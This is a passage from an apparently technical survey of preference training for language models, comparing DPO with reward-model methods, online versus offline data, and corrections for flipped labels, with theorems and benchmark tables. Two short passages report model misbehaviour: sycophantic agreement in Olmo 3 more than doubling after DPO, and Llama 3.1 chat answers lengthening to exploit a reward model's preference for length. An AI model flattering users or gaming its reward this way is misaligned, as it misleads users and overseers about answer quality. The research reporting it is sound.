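The choice of β complicates this comparison. A small β reduces the loss from the penalty but increases DPO's estimation error. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise for DPO is a β of about √(d_P / n), which makes its error about the same size. With that β, the comparison depends only on how many features the reward and the policy each need. Nika and colleagues expect the policy to need more in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require complicated behaviour.

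They also consider the case where no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. If the closest sum is off by up to ε, the bound for the two-stage method gains a 2ε term that no amount of data removes. For DPO, lowering β as the data grows can shrink the corresponding term, provided the policy class contains the best policy. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result that a limited reward model favours DPO.

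Feature counts are only a rough guide, however, because a reward may depend on only a few of its possible features. Shi and colleagues use this to show that the two methods' errors can differ even when their networks have the same number of parameters. In their task, each answer has two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. A method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights can learn this reward with an error of about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

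DPO can't exploit the sparse reward because its policy has to learn how good each first token is, which depends on both the token's own reward and which second tokens the reference model is likely to add. Predicting those second tokens can involve all d features, even though the reward involves only k. If an answer has just one token, there is no second token to predict, and in the simplest linear model the two methods need the same amount of data.

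With 20,000 comparisons and 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the formulas give an error of 0.07 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO. The reward model's guaranteed advantage disappears at about 1.1 million comparisons, where the two formulas give the same error. Both calculations ignore constants, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. The proof also relies on a learning method designed for sparse rewards, which ordinary reward models don't use.

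Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with an ordinary reward model. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, labelled either for general quality or for safety. The explicit reward model ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and its advantage grew as the number of pairs fell.

### Why a reward model might help

Swamy and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why the two-stage method often does better in practice. To find out, they compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, keeping them as alike as possible. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 of the preference pairs that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same pairs.

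They also replaced PPO with DPO in the second stage, so that a difference between the two algorithms couldn't explain the result. The procedure was:

1. Train a reward model on the human preference pairs.
2. Have the policy write 25 summaries of each post.
3. Mark the summary with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
4. Run DPO on these new pairs, with the same settings as before.

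Policies trained in this way beat policies trained by DPO directly on the human pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. One more round of training on the reward model's labels also improved a finished DPO policy, although the reward model had been trained on no labels that the policy hadn't. The lead over DPO was 10 to 12 percentage points and stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long did not close the gap.

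Swamy and colleagues then went through the possible explanations. They treat most of them as incomplete, not as disproved.

Fresh answers carry new information, but their labels contain no new human judgements because they come from a reward model that learned from the old pairs.

**DPO strays further from the reference policy.** Other researchers have shown that this is why DPO needs data covering more of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that it contributes to the gap between direct and two-stage methods, but both of their methods used the same penalty. They add that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO has not closed the gap in other work.

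**More samples make optimisation easier.** If so, still more samples should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

**Better use of varied data does not fully explain the advantage of reward models.** Even with a narrow dataset, in which all the summaries came from one model and GPT-4o picked the preferred one in each pair, an extra round of training with a reward model improved the DPO policy.

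Reward models generalised better to unfamiliar answers, which is one explanation for the difference, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset. A reward built from the sum of token log-probabilities, with no reference policy, was less accurate than an ordinary reward model, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate still. The same order appeared in best-of-N sampling. This explanation therefore leaves open why the implicit reward is harder to learn.

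They keep the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, a difference computer scientists call a *generation–verification gap*. In a maze, for example, you can learn what counts as a good route just by seeing that people prefer routes that reach the exit, but learning the policy directly from comparisons would require examples that settle the right turn at every junction.

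On this account, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward that fits the labels, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. The second stage then considers only policies that are best for simple rewards, while DPO searches all the policies the network can express. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would give the same result if it could search the smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it except by learning the reward first. Every policy corresponds to a reward, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because finding the policy for a given reward requires solving the whole reinforcement learning problem, even though computing the reward from a policy takes only a logarithm.

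In their best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. So judging these summaries doesn't seem to require a large network.

They also tested two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the extra round with a reward model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts shared words only if they are in the same order. Anyone judging by this measure has to know the human summary, and could therefore copy it out. The extra round brought no improvement on this task.

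Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict how closely an answer matched a text that wasn't in its input, so its labels may have been poor.

### Evidence that judging is not the whole story

The hypothesis implies that DPO's implicit reward is hard to learn whenever good answers are hard to produce. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is a counterexample, although it didn't test which method produces the better policy.

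The accuracy gap is also less consistent than Swamy and colleagues' results suggest, since Lin and colleagues found no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

Judging is not always easy either. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports limited success in training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to judge its own answers to problems that are hard to check. Using the resulting judge as a reward model did not improve the policy. The paper's main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters for the same small policy, and it concludes that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the model it trains. For Reddit summaries, however, Swamy and colleagues found that a judge smaller than the policy was good enough.

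## Measured comparisons and the value of fresh samples

Swamy and colleagues measured the gap between direct and two-stage training only on Reddit summarization, but other teams have measured it on chat, safety, code and mathematics. Most head-to-head tests date from 2024 and used models that are now small and old. Their main findings have held up better than their exact numbers: data usually matters more than the algorithm, and DPO works much better when it trains on answers the policy has just generated.

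### The comparisons of 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compares PPO, DPO and iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers between rounds of training and a reward model labels them. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

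A second test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model gave safe answers 42% of the time. DPO raised this only to 55%, while PPO reached 99.5%. DPO did poorly largely because the starting model had never trained on answers like those in the dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 72%, and also removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 81%. Two rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.7%. PPO's answers were still much more helpful, at least according to the scoring model that came with the dataset.

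The widest gap was in competitive programming, where test cases show whether a program works, so a learned reward is unnecessary. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions picked from 1,000 attempts on CodeContests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
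| DPO on existing programs | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

The zero seems to reflect a failed run more than DPO's ability. The model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on programs it had written, and after one epoch it produced meaningless scraps of code. PPO was fragile too, solving only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems before the team tuned its implementation. Had the team stopped there, it would have concluded that iterative DPO was far better.

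In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and changed one component at a time. They averaged scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
| DPO, worst of 14 preference datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO, best of 14 preference datasets | 61.0 |
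| PPO, same data as the line above | 62.2 |
| PPO, reward model enlarged from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.8 |
| The same, with extra maths and code prompts | 62.4 |

Changing the dataset moved DPO's score by 9.5 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset moved the score by 1.2. The best data came from UltraFeedback, where a language model rates each answer separately on several qualities. The worst were votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the visitors often preferred the more toxic answer.

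Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The PPO models were also much more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, which may explain the reasoning gain.

The 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 answers, but a policy trained on it gained only 0.6 points overall. Most of that gain came from school-level maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The larger model was more useful when Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO on prompts from the maths benchmark's training set, which raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% before PPO. PPO can use such prompts without labelled answers because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, whereas DPO needs a preference pair for each prompt.

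### The same loss with fresh and stored answers

PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for these tests to isolate the effect of fresh answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore used IPO's loss to train both an online and an offline policy, each with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the team first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. The policy then kept writing new pairs of answers, and the smaller model picked the winners. Both policies therefore ultimately learned from the same judgements.

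The online policy generally had a higher win rate than the offline policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the team searched over settings only for the offline runs. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimised.

One possible reason was that the online run saw a wider variety of answers. To test this, the team saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Only the order had changed, but on three of the four datasets the result was hardly better than with the original offline pairs. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. The answers therefore have to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

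Better answers didn't help offline training either. When the finished online policy wrote both answers in every pair, an offline policy trained on those pairs barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when the starting model wrote at least one answer in each pair, which again suggests that the answers need to be ones the policy being trained might give.

The offline policy ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly by its implicit reward, compared with slightly under 50% for the online policy, yet the online policy wrote better answers. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline policy can rank a pair correctly through likelihood displacement, which does little to directly improve what the model writes. An online policy trains only on answers it is likely to give, so each update changes its behaviour more directly. Increasing policy size to 11 billion parameters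 slowly narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Why a fixed dataset cannot hold the policy in place

Another weakness of offline training is that its data can leave out answers the trained policy might give. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data include these answers.

As an earlier example showed, DPO's loss doesn't change when probability drifts from two equally liked answers, A and B, to a third, C, that never appears in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B almost 50% each and C one in a million, and the drift raises C to 90% and lowers A and B to 5% each. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 12.1, so with β at 0.1 the KL penalty would be about 1.2. That is more than the maximum reward if rewards range from 0 to 1, but DPO's loss doesn't include this penalty.

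The two-stage method is much safer here, even with a bad reward model. Suppose the reward model was not trained on C either, and wrongly gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The best policy multiplies C's probability relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises it from one in a million to only about 2%.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem. They measure coverage by the largest value of

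π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts and answers. A small value means that the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to everything the trained policy might write. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data, each method's loss relative to the best policy is at most of the order of this ratio times √ε. For DPO, the ratio must be bounded for *every* possible policy. For the two-stage method, it only has to be bounded for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give.

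DPO's condition can't realistically be met for long texts. There are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token answers, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻²³⁵ or less. A policy that always wrote that answer would have a ratio of at least 10²³⁵. The two-stage condition is weaker, but its ratio can still be very large, and it also relies on the reward model's scores being bounded.

The theorem shows that a terrible policy can fit the data almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Training can also move probability to unseen answers that are better than the chosen one. In an example based on one by Song and colleagues, summary A covers none of a post's main points, B covers half and C covers all of them. Each starts with a probability of one third, and the data show only that people prefer B to A. If the network represents the summaries by how much they cover,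 training it to favour B over A also makes it favour C over B. After enough training, A might be at 9%, B at 24% and C at 67%, so the chosen summary, B, has lost probability to a better one.

The same team tested a partial remedy called HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which trains on the fixed pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabeled answers. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. PPO still has higher win rates on this task, so a better penalty seems to close only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

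### Online and iterative DPO step by step

A more complete remedy is to have the policy's new answers judged as well. The basic loop is simple:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person or a model picks the better answer. If there are more than two, the best usually becomes the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one.
3. DPO updates the policy on these pairs.
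4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

*Online* DPO repeats the loop after every update. *Iterative* DPO works through a whole dataset before generating new answers, and often then makes the latest policy the new reference policy. When it does, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but no longer keeps it close to the original model.

In the three-answer example, the loop would soon correct the drift towards C. Once the policy produces C 10% of the time, C appears in about a fifth of the pairs, and a judge who dislikes it can mark it as rejected.

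Fresh answers also make each label more useful. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs, only about 20 contain one. If training on those pairs raises the share to 5%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 100. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this compounding can be very powerful. Let C now stand for how poorly the starting model's answers cover what the learner needs to know, and let ε be the error allowed in the final policy. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed is

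- at least C / ε² for any method that uses only the starting model's answers, in the worst case
- C · log(1/ε) for online DPO, if each batch is large enough

With C at 1,000 and ε at 0.01, that is 10 million comparisons versus about 4,600. The proof assumes that the policy is a simple one built from known features and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it gives no reason to expect savings this large in a real language model.

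Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the practical benefit of fresh samples with Llama 3.1 8B. They also included GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value function. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one right and one wrong solution. For chat, a separate reward model scored the answers. The table gives percentages for separate models trained for maths and for chat.

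| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers after every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline version also trained on the model's own answers, but these were all generated before training began, so its scores were lower because the answers became outdated as the model changed. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally overall, with each scoring higher on one of the chat tests. In maths, the policy could go 100 updates without generating new answers and score just as well (58.9%), though this made chat training unstable.

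These maths results also make the 2024 programming results look less general, because DPO learned well from a program's verdicts. The difference may be because the earlier experiment used correct programs from the dataset when the model had written none, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. Fresh pairs also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. Adding a supervised term for the chosen answer did not help in the maths experiments, and the team thinks this is because the chosen answers' probability did not fall much even without it.

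### Choosing which answers to compare

Sampling from the current policy is the simplest way to get new pairs, but it can waste labels on answers that provide little new information. One alternative is *optimism*, which favours answers whose reward is uncertain but might be high. Kim and colleagues argue that optimistic methods often require objectives that are impractical to optimise.

One proposal is to choose the comparisons with optimal design, a statistical method that selects pairs to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty about any comparison. In a simple setting, mixing these pairs with samples from the policy gives a good policy in two rounds, however poorly the starting model covers the good answers. This requires a known list of features that describes every answer, which a language model doesn't provide in advance.

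Practical systems mostly use simpler rules. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For maths, they tried pairing every right solution with every wrong one, but this did no better than using one random pair.

Fresh samples aren't always the best choice. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, find that fresh samples help most when the best answers are unlikely under the reference policy, because repeated sampling can move the policy towards them gradually. When good answers are already common, offline training can be enough. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that the benefit also depends on how far a model's training has come. Llama 3 learned more from its own answers, while Phi-2, a weaker model, learned more from other models' answers.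 A model that rarely writes good answers has little to learn from comparing its own attempts. Zephyr benefited from its own answers only after a round of training on other models' answers.

### When the separate judge returns

Online training needs far more labels than people can easily provide. Tang and colleagues' online runs used 128,000 judgements (4,000 batches of 32 pairs), and training could not continue until each batch was judged. They therefore used a preference model as the judge. The chat experiments with Llama 3.1 and the iterative DPO in the 2024 dialogue and safety tests also relied on a learned judge.

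Using a reward model to label fresh samples brings back the separate model that DPO was meant to remove. The loss is still DPO's, and there is still no value function, but the developer again has to train or borrow a reward model and run it throughout training. Tajwar and colleagues note that this reward model has still been trained only on old data. New rounds can correct the policy where it departs from the reward model, but not the reward model's own errors.

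The known faults of reward models also recur here. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from its training data. In the Llama 3.1 chat runs, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the team had to correct for this when choosing which version of the policy to keep. Training on chat alone also lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat results than chat alone.

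A learned judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answers or when people label each new batch themselves. Human labelling is slow, but it gives the policy new human judgements about its current answers. A policy can also use its own implicit reward, as Chen and colleagues did, but that adds no outside information.

Several compromises between offline and online training use fewer resources than fully online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes one in which the model writes a single batch of answers before training, and the developer mixes the resulting pairs with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that research a question over many steps, where online training is especially resource-intensive. The fine-tuned agent attempts each task several times, and the two best attempts are paired with the two worst. After filtering, this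 gave about 21,000 pairs for one offline run of DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) keeps the answers fixed and trains a separate preference model to replace each yes-or-no label with a probability. This brings a judge back into training without requiring fresh samples.

### Where direct methods fit now

Recent open models often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same three training stages for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Although DPO began as a replacement for reinforcement learning, in this sequence it prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

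*Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage, which show what DPO adds. The table covers the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering. The last column gives its scores after reinforcement learning was extended from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
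| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 17 benchmarks | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO added 2.0 points on average and improved 14 of the 17 scores, including most of those for maths and code. It made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning then improved this greatly. DPO improved chat, but reinforcement learning then made it worse, and the longer reinforcement learning run removed all of DPO's gain. In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO added 2.2 points and reinforcement learning added another 2.8.

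The order of training stages also seems to matter. *Olmo 3* reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. But the stage-by-stage scores can't show how the model would have done if the team had put the effort that went into DPO into something else.

The preference labels in this recipe differ greatly from the human choices that DPO was designed for. In one part of Olmo 3's preference data, with 125,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. Nobody judged these pairs, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The pairs from the two Qwen models are entirely off-policy, which seems to go against the evidence for fresh samples, but the later reinforcement learning stage supplies fresh samples.

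Models can learn unwanted habits from cheap labels along with useful ones. The study of sycophancy found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's view to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the pairs from the larger and smaller models.

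Not every developer uses all three stages. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary chat model whose training stops after DPO, which uses the same preference data as Olmo 3. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that goes straight from fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. A program can check the answer to every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning data, so its developers saw no reason to train a reward model whose errors might outweigh the useful signal.

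## Labels flipped at random

Direct methods and reward models both depend on preference labels, and some of those labels are wrong. A labeller may misread an answer, lose concentration or click the wrong button. These errors affect pairs more or less at random, so enough data can average them out, but it can't average out mistakes that labellers share.

### How many labels are wrong

Researchers usually estimate the error rate by checking labels against a more trusted set, such as experts' choices. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected estimates of this kind from earlier work, including these:

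| Who or what chose | Data | Disagreement with the trusted label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's dialogue data | 28–30% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

These figures probably overstate the number of mistakes, because the trusted labels contain mistakes too. Two labellers who each independently choose wrongly 16% of the time will disagree on 27% of pairs, which is the rate of disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers.

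Many disagreements also involve answers of nearly equal quality, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for these. If every pair had a reward gap of 1.7, two labellers who followed the model exactly would disagree about 27% of the time without either making a mistake. In one simulation, Gao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to draw labels at random from a reward model's scores. Their settings imply that about 21% of labels for summaries and 29% for dialogue would contradict the scores. If the scores were on the right scale, the randomness already in the model could account for much of the disagreement in the table.

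A true flip reverses the label however far apart the answers are in reward. The flip rate ε is the share of labels reversed this way. Flips are hard to distinguish from near-ties, because different combinations of reward gap and flip rate can fit the same votes. If 70% of labels favour answer A, the reward gap may be 0.85 with no flips, or 1.61 with a flip rate of 20%. Pairs with an obvious winner could be used to estimate ε, since no answer can win more than 1 − ε of its labels on average. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so in practice developers guess ε or tune it.

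### What flips do to the reward

Suppose an attentive labeller would prefer A with probability p. With flips, the label favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A true gap of 2 gives p = 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the label favours A only 73% of the time, so the gap appears to be 0.99. The table gives the apparent gap in other cases.

| True reward gap | Apparent gap, ε = 0.2 | Apparent gap, ε = 0.4 |
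|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 1.39 | 0.41 |

If each label is flipped with probability ε below one half, the better answer still appears better, but by a smaller margin. Small reward gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, and large ones are capped. An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward both learn these smaller gaps, because they minimise the same loss, so the resulting policy shifts less towards the better answers than it should.

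Flips also break the Bradley–Terry assumption that gaps add up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the apparent gaps are both 0.99, but the apparent gap between A and C is 1.32, less than their sum of 1.98. No set of rewards fits all three gaps. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are still in the right order. Otherwise, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs are compared most often, as they did when the policy network was too limited.

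All this assumes many labels for each pair. With one label per pair, a large network can memorise the wrong labels, and DPO's weighting makes this worse. Once the policy has learned to put the better answer ahead by a margin of 2, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one gets 0.88, so one wrong label has about as much weight as seven correct ones.

### How much damage flips do

Gao and colleagues measured the damage from wrong labels in an experiment where they controlled every label. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and ran DPO.

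When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Random flips, Bradley–Terry variation and random errors in the reward scores all did similar damage at the same noise rate. Raising β did not help and sometimes hurt, and stronger dropout was clearly harmful.

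The shape of this curve is roughly what we would expect statistically. Flips shrink the signal in each label by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to compensate for the noise grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels when ε is 0.2, 6 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

Im and Li prove that a model can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite flips, though in a much simplified setting. There are only two possible answers, each one token long. The hidden vectors of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, and people prefer one answer in the first cluster and the other in the second. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error stays near zero for flip rates up to

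½ − c · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of pairs, k measures how tight the clusters are and c is a constant. With enough pairs, the limit approaches one half. With loose clusters it takes far more pairs to get there. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

To test it, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to statements about a personality trait, flipping some of the labels. For one trait, the average hidden vectors of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up well as the flip rate rose. For another, the distance was 5.1, and accuracy began to fall steadily at a much lower flip rate. A developer can measure this distance before training to estimate how much noise a dataset is likely to tolerate. However, both the theorem and the test concern only how well the model ranks pairs, and in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, a policy that ranked pairs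 badly wrote the better answers.

### Smoothing the labels

The simplest correction treats every label as only probably right. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's designers, described it in a 2023 note as conservative DPO, or cDPO. Writing z for the margin, the loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

which mixes DPO's loss for the pair with its loss for the same pair reversed. The weight on each update changes from σ(−z) to σ(−z) − ε. It reaches zero at

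z = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

or 1.39 when ε is 0.2, and it is negative beyond that, so training pulls the margin back. Ordinary DPO would settle at the same margin if 80% of many labels favoured the chosen answer.

IPO also pulls back pairs that overshoot its target, but its pull keeps growing with the distance, while cDPO's never exceeds ε.

Smoothing the labels caps the margin, which stops a single label from driving an answer's probability to zero. But it shrinks the reward gaps a second time instead of undoing the flips. With ε at 0.2, flips make a true gap of 2 look like 0.99, and smoothing reduces it to 0.56.

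### Subtracting the flipped loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the second term. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, uses

loss = [ (1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is DPO's ordinary loss. To see why this works, let L₁ be the loss for the correct label and L₂ the loss for the wrong one. The training label is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average loss is

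[ (1 − ε)((1 − ε)L₁ − εL₂) + ε((1 − ε)L₂ − εL₁) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The L₂ terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L₁ / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this equals L₁. So, on average, training on noisy labels minimises the loss for clean ones.

The price is more variation around the average. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

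for n pairs and a simple policy built from d features, provided that the starting model's answers cover those features well. Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, the same factor as before.

The loss can also fail in practice if the network can memorise each label separately, because the method relies on right and wrong labels for similar pairs balancing each other. Each pair has a weight of σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never drops below one third when ε is 0.2, and the loss for a single label has no lower limit. Overestimating ε is also dangerous, because with ε set to 0.2, training pushes two answers apart without limit if their labels agree more than 80% of the time.

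When the flip rate is known, rDPO can match DPO trained on clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs from a film-review task like the one used to test DPO in 2023. They removed close pairs and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had an average true reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO had 0.88, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, the team tried four values of ε and found 0.1 best. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

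### Letting the policy overrule a label

A single flip rate for the whole dataset assumes that a plausible label is as likely to be wrong as an absurd one. Several newer methods instead use the policy itself to estimate which labels are wrong.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a bounded term, σ(−z), to DPO's loss and weights it α times as heavily as the original loss. Used alone, the bounded term would favour whichever answer wins most of the labels, at any flip rate below one half. It would do so regardless of the size of that majority, which is one reason to keep some of the DPO loss.

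Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO), predicts it from the answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards, since long or confusing answers should cause more mistakes. If p is the policy's predicted chance of the label before any flip, the loss is

loss = −log( (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) )

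Like rDPO, this recovers the true reward gaps if ε is right, but any ε above zero limits how much one bad label can raise the loss.

The table compares the weight each loss gives to a pair, with ε at 0.2 and ROPO's α at its usual 14. A margin of −4 means the policy strongly disagrees with the label.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
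| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ROPO | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| FA-DPO | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO give the most weight to labels that are implausible under the policy. ROPO and FA-DPO give these labels little weight, somewhat as KTO does. If FA-DPO estimates that a label was more likely flipped than not, it reverses the label.

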